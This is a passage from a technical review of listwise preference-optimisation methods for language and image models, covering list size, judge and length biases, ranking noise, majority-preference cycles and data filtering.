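Haldar and colleagues did not include DPO in their writing tests, so the results do not directly compare lists with pairs. Across four models, Plackett–Luce policies won between 49% and 69% of comparisons with the base model, and total variation policies won between 55% and 95%. The base models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a policy could win many comparisons just by answering the question. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model replied with an unrelated question. The Plackett–Luce version repeated the prompt and then a single token until it ran out of space, while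 both f-RPO versions named the Chihuahua.

### Lists of images

Listwise training has also been applied to image generators. In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined users' preferences between images for the same caption into ranked lists. They then used a version of the Plackett–Luce loss to train the widely used SDXL and other diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They report that their method, Diffusion-LPO, consistently beat pairwise DPO on visual quality and agreement with preferences, in tasks including generating images from text, editing images and adapting to individual users' tastes.

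This result favours Plackett–Luce more strongly than the results for text do, perhaps partly because of how the lists were made. If one user preferred image 1 to image 2, and another preferred image 2 to image 3, a combined list also puts image 1 above image 3, although nobody compared them. A pairwise method trained on the original choices would lack that comparison, so the fair baseline is DPO on all the pairs in the combined list. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) introduces Diffusion LAIR, a later listwise method for image models that uses reward scores as well as groups of images, much as LiPO-λ does for text.

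### Do longer lists help?

Three groups found that adding responses improved results. In Liu and colleagues' summarisation task, most losses did better with longer lists than with pairs, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Zhao and colleagues found that many losses did best with eight responses, the longest lists they tried, and that OPO did best on lists of more than four. In Haldar and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, longer lists improved the correlation and the share of prompts on which the policy picked the best response, with both Plackett–Luce and the total variation version of f-RPO.

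Tang and Feng's results are less clear. They used the Mallows loss throughout and varied both the list size and the number of positions recorded in the ranking.

| List size | Positions recorded | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | best | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| 3 | best | 40.3% | 50.5% | 36.3% |
| 3 | top two (full ranking) | 39.6% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
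| 5 | best | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | top three | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| 5 | top four (full ranking) | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Tang and Feng conclude that larger lists generally help, and that even three responses are significantly better than two. When the ranking records only the best response, the raw win rate rises with list size, from 48.7% to 50.5% to 51.2%. But the total increase of 2.5 points is about one standard error of the difference (2.4), and the other two columns show no trend.

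The best setting, a top-two ranking of five responses, beat pairs by 2.6 points on the length-controlled measure, about seven times the reported standard error of the difference. On Arena-Hard it led by 0.7 points, well within the 95% margin of about 2 points on each score. Picking the best of six alternatives after the test also tends to overstate its advantage.

Recording more than two positions did not clearly help. With lists of five, the raw win rates are all within 2 points of one another, which is less than the standard error of the difference between any two. The length-controlled win rates fall as more positions are recorded, from 42.0% to 41.1% to 39.9%, by more than their reported errors. Arena-Hard scores do not show this decline and are highest when the top three positions are recorded.

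The reported errors are also probably too small for this purpose, because they exclude variation between training runs. Recording the second position lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 points with lists of three but raised it by 2.8 points with lists of five. This difference could be a real effect of list size or the result of chance variation between runs. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower positions are harder to rank reliably, which would explain why recording the complete ranking gave no improvement over recording only the top two.

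Zhao and colleagues' test of depth suggests the opposite. They kept lists of eight but counted only the top four positions in OPO's loss. The policy's win rate fell from 64.3% to 61.9% under one reward model and from 61.4% to 59.4% under another, which is about the same as with lists of four. With 1,968 test prompts, each drop is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Why the results on list size conflict

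The studies built their short lists differently. Liu and colleagues sampled every response from the policy, two for each short list and eight for each long one. On average, the best of two random samples is better than 67% of the policy's responses, and the best of eight is better than 89%. A longer list therefore gives the policy a better response to learn from, even if the loss ignores the order of the rest.

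Tang and Feng's pairs already had this advantage because each pair was the best and worst of five sampled responses. Using all five added only the three middle responses, so one would expect a smaller improvement.

Their choice of loss may also make depth look less useful, because the Mallows loss doesn't use the lower positions at first. But Plackett–Luce, which uses them from the start, gained nothing from the second position either. With lists of five, its length-controlled win rate was 41.3% when the data recorded only the best response and 40.1% with the top two. The raw win rate and the Arena-Hard result hardly changed.

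Haldar and colleagues' test, by contrast, uses Spearman's correlation, which counts mistakes at every position in a list of five, so training on more positions directly prepares a model for the test. A win rate measures only the answers that a policy writes. Learning to order the fourth and fifth responses could therefore appear more valuable under one measure than the other, even if every label were correct.

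Longer lists also take more work to generate and label, and these experiments add responses to a fixed set of prompts instead of holding the total budget constant. Eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts make 80,000 responses, the same number as two responses to each of 40,000 prompts. Labelling can grow faster than the number of responses. Liu and colleagues' reward model compared every pair, so a list of two needed one comparison and a list of eight needed 28. It remains open whether the same budget would do more good spread over more prompts.

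Tang and Feng's top-two Mallows loss, trained on around 40% of the data, performed about as well as DPO trained on the full dataset. But it would save little training time. A full run with the Mallows loss took 3.5 hours, against 1.5 for DPO, so a run on 40% of the data would take roughly 1.4 hours.

### When the labeller is also the judge

When the same model labels the training lists and judges the results, a policy trained with a listwise loss can score well by reproducing that model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues used one reward model to label the lists, choose which saved version of each policy to test, and calculate a win rate. On dialogue, the LiPO-λ policy's replies beat the reference replies 92.6% of the time according to this reward model, but only 47.9% of the time according to PaLM 2. The reward model's win rates are therefore a poor measure of absolute quality. LiPO-λ still ranked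 first under PaLM 2, so the comparison between losses is more reliable than the win rates.

The ranking of the losses can depend on the judge. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B, Plackett–Luce had the highest win rate of any loss (83.6%) when judged by ArmoRM, which had also labelled the training lists. On AlpacaEval, Plackett–Luce scored 4 points below OPO and 3 points below the simple scheme that pairs the best response with each of the others.

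Haldar and colleagues' ranking tests depend even more heavily on a single reward model, because it provided the correct order for both the training lists and the test lists. The same five generators also wrote the responses in both. Before filtering, the weakest generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, finished last on 80% of prompts. A policy could improve its correlation by learning to recognise that model's style, without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. Their tests of writing avoid this problem by using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

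Even with an outside judge, the result can depend on which model is used. In Tang and Feng's Arena-Hard test with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the top-two Mallows policy had a win rate of 37.2% and the DPO policy 32.6%. When they repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, the advantage disappeared, with win rates of 25.8% and 25.9%. The Mallows loss on single pairs did best with this judge, at 27.4%.

### Longer answers

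Most of the Mallows loss's advantage on Llama-3-8B also disappears with length control. Its top-two version beat DPO by 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate but by 0.7 on the length-controlled one, less than two standard errors. Plackett–Luce with the same rankings was 7.5 points ahead of DPO on the raw measure and 1.1 behind on the length-controlled one. This suggests that both listwise policies wrote longer answers, and that the judge scored those answers higher because of their length.

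Tang and Feng trained two other models. The table shows by how many percentage points the top-two Mallows loss beat DPO on one pair.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +12.8 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | +3.7 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +17.7 | +6.3 | +0.1 |

Listwise training keeps a clear lead after length control only on Mistral, and Arena-Hard shows no difference there. On Llama, the best length-controlled result came from SimPO, a pairwise method, which scored 44.2% against 42.0% for the top-two Mallows loss. On the raw measure, SimPO was 14 points behind. Like PRO, SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

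Length control can overcorrect if the extra text is useful, as it might be in an explanation that needs several steps. But a reward model or AI judge that scores padded answers higher would rank the sky response B above A, and a listwise loss would then train the policy to write more answers like B.

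## How ranking errors arise and enter the loss

Some ranking errors are systematic. For example, a reward model that scores padded answers too highly affects every list that contains one. Others are one-off mistakes, such as when a labeller drags a response to the wrong place and records A, C, B instead of A, B, C.

Random mistakes do less harm when there is plenty of data. Suppose people prefer A to C 88% of the time, and labellers reverse a random quarter of the comparisons. A still wins 69% of the recorded comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many of them would score A about 0.8 above C instead of 2, so the gap shrinks but the order is right. If the mistakes always favour the same kind of response, more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a wrong order.

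Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied DPO and related pairwise losses on a simplified task in which the model chooses between two one-token answers. They proved that if the prompts that call for each answer are easy to tell apart and the dataset is large enough, the error rate on new cases stays near zero until the share of flipped labels gets close to one half. If the prompts are hard to tell apart, the model needs far more data to tolerate the same noise.

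### Near ties and disagreement

Im and Li distinguish mislabelling, which flips every comparison with the same probability, from uncertainty, which makes mistakes more likely when two responses are close in quality. Under uncertainty, the better response wins with probability

σ( (r(better) − r(worse)) / ω )

where a larger ω means less certain labellers, and ω = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising ω from 1 to 2 increases the chance that a labeller puts the false answer C above B from 27% to 38%, and above A from 12% to 27%.

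Labellers often record ties when given the option. *ResponseRank* uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and recorded a tie in 26% of judgements. If each of the six pairs in a list of four had an independent 26% chance of being a tie, about 84% of lists would contain at least one. Ties tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but a strict ranking of four responses will often include an arbitrary choice.

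People disagree with one another at a similar rate. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human preferences, are noisy. Neither figure measures only mistakes, because two careful people can disagree about whether the brief answer A is better than the padded answer B.

Expert rankings can be noisy too. *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used rankings of four images or videos, many of them by professors and graduate students who specialise in generating such material. These experts trained on the judging criteria before they voted. Some votes still departed from the usual pattern, which the researchers attributed to differences in taste and occasional slips in using the voting site. Text is probably harder to rank, since people can take in four pictures at a glance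 but have to read four answers.

### Position bias and inconsistent AI judges

AI judges add their own errors. These include position bias, which means favouring a response because of where it appears in the prompt, and inconsistency, which shows up as cycles in a judge's preferences.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's pairwise preferences form a cycle. They collected answers to AlpacaEval prompts from three language models and had a judge compare each pair in both orders, averaging the results to reduce position bias. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% regardless of which models were compared. Tossing a coin for each comparison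 would produce cycles 25% of the time.

Cycles reveal only some of a judge's mistakes. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and the judge gets each comparison wrong independently with probability e. It then produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), so a cycle rate of 8.5% implies an error rate of about 9%. But real mistakes are more common between outputs ranked close together, and a judge that wrongly prefers B to A but gets the other two comparisons right produces the consistent order B, A, C. The true error rate is therefore likely to be higher than 9%. Both judges are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

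Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that position bias was a major cause of the cycles but not the only one. For the stronger judge, averaging over both orders worked better than picking one order at random. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to remove such contradictions from judges' training data, reports that six prompt templates tested earlier brought only limited improvement.

Cancelling position bias also takes more calls for a list than for a pair. Two calls cover both orders of a pair, but four responses have 24 possible orders. Rotating the list puts each response in every position once with only four calls, but leaves the other 20 orders untested.

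When the researchers averaged the judge's preferences over all prompts, the win rates of 20 language models contained no cycles. Mistakes on single prompts largely cancel out in a comparison of models, but not within a training list, which usually contains one ranking of one set of responses.

### Reward-model errors

A reward model gives each response a single score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, and it produces the same ranking every time. That ranking can still be wrong. *ResponseRank* reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority of labellers on 74% of new comparisons after two passes through the training data, and on 71% after three. Some of the disagreement comes from the labellers, but the drop after the third pass suggests that the model had begun to memorise noise.

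The reward model's errors also inflate the top-ranked response's score more in a longer list. Suppose the responses' true qualities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent and just as large. The top-ranked response's score then overstates its quality by 0.4 on average in a list of two, and by 1.0 in a list of eight. Its average true quality rises by the same 0.6 between the two lists, so the longer list still supplies a better response to learn from. But that response is also more likely to have a feature that the reward model overrates.

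Wu and colleagues saw a possible effect of such errors when they trained policies on their own responses, ranked by a reward model. With the Plackett–Luce loss, moving from two responses per prompt to four lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 25.0% to 23.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 7.8% to 5.9%, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers suggest that longer lists require finer distinctions, which the reward model makes less reliably. However, the differences are small, and other measures moved in the opposite direction.

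### Majority preferences that form a cycle

A list can also have no correct ranking because people want different things. Suppose three answers to the sky question are all correct, but one is brief, one is detailed and one uses an everyday analogy. A third of people rank them brief, detailed, analogy; another third rank them detailed, analogy, brief; and the rest rank them analogy, brief, detailed. Two thirds then prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to analogy, and two thirds prefer analogy to brief.

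In this case, known as the Condorcet paradox, nobody has made a mistake and each person's ranking is consistent, but any single ranking of the three answers contradicts a two-thirds majority on at least one pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle, assuming no exact ties. In a cycle, the brief answer would need a higher score than the detailed one, which would need a higher score than the analogy, which would need a higher score than the brief answer, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease down that order match every preference. The result covers every method that gives each response one score, including DPO and the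 listwise losses.

To estimate how common cycles might be, they drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the mixtures had a cycle. They also proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if there are at least three labellers and no response is overwhelmingly better than the others.

That theorem is less worrying for lists of four or eight responses, because it keeps the number of labellers fixed while the number of responses increases, and doesn't give the probability of a cycle in a short list. It also assumes that labellers draw their rankings from a common Plackett–Luce model. In a very large population under this model, majorities always prefer the response with the higher score, so there are no cycles. The theorem's cycles come from asking a limited number of people about many responses of similar quality, whereas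 the three-answer example involves a lasting conflict between groups.

Small panels can produce cycles by chance. If three labellers rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time. A list of four responses contains four sets of three, so random rankings would produce 0.2 such cycles on average. A list of eight contains 56 sets, which raises the average to 3.1. Labellers who mostly agree would produce far fewer.

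Methods for building a ranking handle cycles differently. OpenAssistant's voting rule breaks a cycle by dropping the weakest majority. The labels for LiPO-λ are average probabilities of winning, so all three answers would be labelled 0.5 and the list would contribute nothing to the loss. A model trained with the Plackett–Luce loss on equal numbers of rankings from the three groups would give the answers equal scores. In each case, the result doesn't show that each group has a clear favourite.

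Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose giving users several responses to choose from. They prove that a suitably trained policy offering k responses can guarantee a probability of k/(k + 1) that a random user prefers at least one of them to any rival's single response. They also prove that no policy can guarantee a higher probability in general.

### Why longer lists are harder to rank

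Even if everyone agrees about quality, a longer list is more likely to contain a near tie. Suppose K responses have qualities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that every pair of neighbours is more than g apart is (1 − (K − 1)g)^K, for any g up to 1/(K − 1). Integrating this over g gives the expected smallest gap:

1 / (K² − 1)

The table also shows the expected gap between the best and worst responses and the chance that at least two responses are within 0.05 of each other.

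| List size | Expected smallest gap | Expected gap, best to worst | Chance of a gap under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 4 | 1/15 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 8 | 1/63 | 0.78 | 97% |

The table is only an illustration. Real responses may be much closer together than those in the table if they are sampled from one policy, or further apart if they come from models of very different ability.

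The complete order of a longer list is much less likely to be right, even though a typical pair from the list is just as reliable. Any two responses have about a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of each other, whatever the length of the list. But a list of eight has 28 pairs, so it contains 2.7 of these doubtful pairs on average, compared with 0.6 in a list of four.

Longer lists are also harder to rank entirely correctly, even if the gaps between neighbouring responses stay the same, because the labeller has more choices to make. If neighbours always differ by 1 in score, the Plackett–Luce model gives the correct order a probability of 0.73 for two responses, 0.31 for four and 0.05 for eight.

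As the list grows, the best and worst responses, the pair that many DPO studies keep, become less likely to be ranked in the wrong order. Picking the single best response becomes harder, however, because the expected gap between first and second place in a list of K responses is 1/(K + 1), which falls from 1/3 in a list of two to 1/9 in a list of eight.

### A wrong ranking in the Plackett–Luce loss

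How much harm a wrong ranking does depends on which response is misplaced. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the Plackett–Luce loss for four recorded orders and how strongly each one pushes the three rewards up or down.

| Recorded order | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 0.72 | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
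| A, C, B | 1.72 | +0.33 | −0.98 | +0.64 |
| C, A, B | 2.72 | −0.40 | −0.51 | +0.91 |
| B, C, A | 3.53 | −1.55 | +0.76 | +0.79 |

Swapping B and C doesn't change the first stage. The labeller still picks A from the full list, so A gets the same push as before. Only the second stage is wrong, and it pushes the false answer C up and B down. Swapping the last two responses raises the loss by exactly the difference between their scores, which is 1 here. If B and C were nearly tied, the loss would hardly change. The wrong order would still push their scores apart, but this does little damage when the two responses are almost equal in quality.

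Moving C, the worst response, to first place introduces an error in the first stage, which chooses from the full list. That stage now pushes C up by 0.91 and A, the best response, down by 0.67. The second stage correctly ranks A above B, but it pushes A up by only 0.27, so the net push on A is downward.

Moving A to last place is worse, because the loss pushes the last response down at every stage. In a list of K responses, one wrongly ranked last can receive a downward push of almost K − 1, while one wrongly ranked first can receive an upward push of at most 1. A longer list therefore has more stages at which the loss can push down a good response that a judge has misread.

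The DPO loss on all three pairs treats these errors more evenly. The order C, A, B pushes C up by 1.61, because C wins two comparisons, and the order B, C, A pushes A down by 1.61. Compared with this loss, Plackett–Luce reduces the effect of wrongly ranking an output first but does little to reduce the effect of wrongly ranking one last.

Wrong rankings also gain influence as training proceeds. At the start, every implicit reward is zero and all six orders have the same loss, log 6 or 1.79, so a wrong list pushes as hard as a correct one. Once the scores reach 2, 1 and 0, a correct list pushes C down by 0.36, while a list with C in first place pushes it up by 0.91. If 28% of the lists had this error and the rest were correct, the pushes on C would cancel.

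### Training on corrupted rankings

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of errors by corrupting UltraFeedback's rankings of four responses. For a near-tie error, they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. For a top-rank error, they moved a lower response to first place. They corrupted either 40% or all of the training lists, then measured how well the trained model's ranking of new responses matched the uncorrupted rankings. The table gives this agreement as Kendall's τ for ordinary DPO and the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss.

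| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | Qwen3-0.6B, Plackett–Luce | Qwen3-8B, DPO | Qwen3-8B, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.348 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

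Near-tie errors did limited damage. Even when every training list contained one, τ fell by only about 0.04 for both losses and both models. Each swap reverses only one of the six pairs in a list. When the two responses had equal scores, the swap replaces one arbitrary order with another.

The training signal almost disappeared when every list had the wrong response in first place. Moving a response to first place reverses one pair if it was second and three if it was last. But the other three responses stay in the correct order, and the later stages of the Plackett–Luce loss train on that order. This could explain why Plackett–Luce kept a τ of about 0.1 while DPO fell close to zero.

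Listwise training with Plackett–Luce often beat pairwise training with DPO even when the rankings contained errors. On Qwen3-8B, it did so under every condition. On Qwen3-0.6B, the results were mixed, with DPO ahead when every list had a near-tie error and Plackett–Luce ahead when every list had a top-rank error. Wu and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5 models, and Plackett–Luce scored higher in all eight comparisons they report. The largest difference was on the 7-billion-parameter model with top-rank errors in 40% of lists, where Plackett–Luce scored 0.341 and DPO 0.138.

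On Qwen3-8B, Plackett–Luce already led DPO by 0.046 with uncorrupted rankings, and its lead was between 0.019 and 0.064 with corrupted ones, so the experiment does not show that Plackett–Luce resists noise better in general. Some of the lead could also come from the extra information in the full rankings, because DPO trained only on comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response.

The smaller differences may be chance, since Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO did better with near-tie errors in 40% of lists (0.365) than with none (0.333), most likely because of variation between runs. The same setting of their noise-tolerant loss also has a τ of 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another. A difference of 0.02 between two methods is weak evidence that one is better, but the collapse under top-rank errors is far too large to be chance.

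The corrupted lists are also simpler than real ones. Both the training and test rankings came from GPT-4's scores, so a policy that learned GPT-4's biases would not be penalised for them in this test. The top-rank errors promote worse responses, so the experiment does not cover the case where a good response ends up last.

### Longer rankings and noise in ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* provides the most direct test of how ranking size affects training under noise, but it ranks comparisons by strength rather than responses by quality. One of its rankings might put "A over C" first and "A over B" second, because labellers agreed more strongly in preferring A to C, the false answer, than to B, the padded one. The comparisons in a ranking can come from different prompts. A Plackett–Luce loss fits the reward model's score differences to this order. Every ranking also has an extra item at the bottom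 with a fixed score of zero, which trains the model to score each winner above its loser.

The experiments measured strength by agreement among MultiPref's four labellers. When this measure was intact, longer rankings worked better. Rankings of two comparisons beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the full rankings, which averaged 4.6 comparisons, beat both. On RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, models trained on the full rankings scored 55.6% and those trained with Bradley–Terry scored 52.6%, averaged over 30 training runs.

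The researchers then shuffled the strength values among a chosen share of the comparisons, leaving the winners and losers unchanged. With half of the values shuffled, the full rankings did worse than the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't use strength. Rankings of two comparisons were much less affected. When the strength values were completely random, performance fell sharply as the rankings grew from two comparisons to four.

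A longer ranking is more likely to contain noisy values. If half of the values are shuffled, a ranking of two items has a 75% chance of containing at least one shuffled value, and a ranking of five has a 97% chance. Each wrong value also affects more comparisons in a longer ranking, because the Plackett–Luce loss compares every item with all those below it.

Ranked lists of responses use the same loss, so they may well become more sensitive to noise in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong position in a list of responses turns a loser into a winner, which a wrong strength value in *ResponseRank* never does. The *ResponseRank* result doesn't conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, because they compared two losses on lists of four, while *ResponseRank* kept the same loss and changed the size of the rankings.

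## Filtering ranked data and what it costs

When a reward model ranks the responses, its scores also show which ones are close, so the simplest way to deal with near ties is to discard every list that contains one. This removes some wrong rankings, but it also shrinks the dataset and changes the mix of prompts. The share of lists discarded grows quickly with list size.

### The f-RPO filter

Haldar and colleagues filtered their data this way before training any models. They started with 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split into 3,000 for training, 400 for validation and 600 for testing, and ended up with 3,854 complete lists of five responses. In 444 of these lists (11.5%), at least two responses had the same score.

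Exact ties were common because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, where many of the scores fell, the format can only represent multiples of 0.125, so two slightly different scores can round to the same value.

The filter looks at the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking:

Δ_min = the smallest of score(yᵢ) − score(yᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 4

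Haldar and colleagues kept a list only if Δ_min was at least 0.5, which left 2,279 lists, or 59%. Most of the 1,575 rejected lists (1,131) had no exact ties but had at least one adjacent margin below 0.5.

A gap of 0.5 is small on this scale, since the median gap between the best and worst responses was 17.9. The reward model learned from pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, so if its probabilities are accurate, a gap of 0.5 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response 62% of the time. The filter removes the closest cases, but a list can pass and still contain a pair whose order is quite doubtful.

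The filter also changed the mix of tasks. It kept lists for 68% of the prompts from UltraChat, a set of conversations, but only 43% of those from FLAN, a collection of language tasks such as classification and translation. FLAN's share of the data fell from 30% to 23%. Many FLAN tasks have short answers, so several models probably gave the same answer and got almost the same score.

Haldar and colleagues applied the same filtering rule to the test lists, which left 369 of the 600 test prompts. The ranking results therefore measure how well the trained models order clearly separated responses, not close ones. The writing tests avoid this limit because they used all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Their ablations varied the list size and the divergence but not the filter, so they don't show whether filtering improved the policies.

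### Why long lists lose more

The earlier formula for near ties among K responses, with qualities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, also gives the share of lists that pass a filter requiring all neighbours to be at least δ apart. To derive it, sort the qualities and close up the required gaps. Leave the lowest quality where it is, lower the next by δ, the one after that by 2δ, and so on, until the highest has moved down by (K − 1)δ. Every list that passes now fits between 0 and 1 − (K − 1)δ, and every sorted list within that shorter range comes from exactly one list that passes. The share of lists that pass is therefore the chance that K random qualities all fall within the shorter range:

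(1 − (K − 1)δ)^K

List size appears twice in this formula because a longer list has more gaps to fit into the same range and more responses to fit into what is left. The table shows the result for δ = 0.05.

| List size | Lists kept | Responses generated per list kept | Threshold that would keep half the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 2.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 52% | 7.7 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 33% | 15 | 0.032 |
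| 8 | 3% | 251 | 0.012 |

With lists of eight, a developer would have to generate and score about 250 responses to get one usable list. Lists of 21 or more could never pass, because 20 gaps of 0.05 fill the whole range. Lowering the threshold keeps more lists, but keeping half the lists of eight would require a threshold of 0.012, compared with 0.29 for pairs. A gap of 0.012 offers little protection against a wrong order.

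Most of the discarded data is sound. An average list of eight outputs has about 25 clear pairs out of 28, but the filter usually discards the whole list because of the other three.

The filter can pass fewer real lists than the formula predicts. If response qualities were uniformly distributed, with the same median gap between best and worst as in Haldar and colleagues' data, about 67% of lists would pass, compared with the actual 59%. Four of their five generators averaged between 16.7 and 18.7, while the weakest averaged 4.0. The weak model widened the overall range but did not separate the other four responses. If all five responses had come from a single policy, as in Tang and Feng's experiments, the same threshold would probably have removed more lists.

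### Removing pairs that contradict a reward model

Most evidence on whether filtering helps comes from pairwise data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, by scoring both responses in every pair with a separate reward model and checking whether the recorded winner scored higher. In four of the datasets, the winner scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth dataset contained only code, where errors are easier to spot, and its winners scored lower less often.

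This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 74.5% of pairs. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so half of the pairs a filter removes have correct labels. The filter still raises the accuracy of the remaining labels from 85% to 97%. But if the labels and the reward model share a bias, they agree on wrong answers more often, and the improvement is smaller.

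Removing the contradictory pairs from each dataset improved the trained models' scores on almost all benchmarks. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.3% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when trained on unfiltered UltraFeedback data and 54.8% when trained on the filtered data. Most of these benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so the gains on those can't come from a judge that shares the reward model's preferences.

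The filter worked less well when it was the only step in building a new dataset. Djuhera and colleagues combined samples from all five sources into a mixture called UltraMix. They applied the reward filter and a filter on prompt quality, then added samples for tasks that had become too rare. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO is the best of the original datasets.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
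|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Mixture, reward filter only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Mixture, all steps except the reward filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Mixture, all steps | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Leaving the reward filter out of the full recipe lowered scores by more than 3 points on both models. The mixture filtered only by reward scored below TuluDPO, but this doesn't show that the filter did harm, because TuluDPO is a different and better-curated dataset. The fair comparison would be with the same mixture before any filtering.

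A shift in the mix of tasks explains part of the problem, as it might with FLAN. Information-seeking prompts made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but only 28.5% of an early version of UltraMix, which used the reward and quality filters. The share of reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. On the Llama model, that version barely beat TuluDPO, with an average of 54.2. Adding 17,000 maths and coding samples raised the average to 55.4, and adding just 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning samples raised it to 56.0. Filtering only by score can therefore unintentionally remove a skill from the data.

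### Relabelling by people and models

The reward model that ranked Haldar and colleagues' lists was itself trained on heavily filtered data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining millions of pairs. Where the main reward model disagreed with a recorded label, a group of language models made the final decision.

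The first stage collected more labels around doubtful pairs instead of dropping them. Whenever the current reward model got a human-checked pair wrong, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling. If the model got the pair right with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, so a pair it got right with 90% confidence added only one more.

In a test of one round of curation, filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, human curation raised the score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had guidance on what to look for in each case, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. A second opinion seems to help most when it uses evidence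 that the first did not.

More data did not make up for poor labels. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version, the reward model did no better than the one trained on the small initial set. They also reversed the labels of the pairs they had discarded, which improved the reward model at every stage. If the discarded pairs had been near ties, or right half the time, reversing them would have added only noise. Most must have been in the wrong order, so this filter was finding definite mistakes, whereas the f-RPO filter removes near ties whether or not they are mistakes.

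### Dropping difficult pairs during training

A filter can also work inside the training loop. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, propose RAPPO, a change to DPO that drops what they call the hardest, most ambiguous samples. Their algorithm repeats these steps for every batch of pairs:

1. Calculate π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser) for each pair, and set aside the pairs for which this ratio is at most a threshold τ, usually 1. In these pairs, the reference policy does not clearly favour the winner.
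2. Sort the pairs set aside by their current loss.
3. Discard the q pairs with the highest loss, and train on the rest of the batch.

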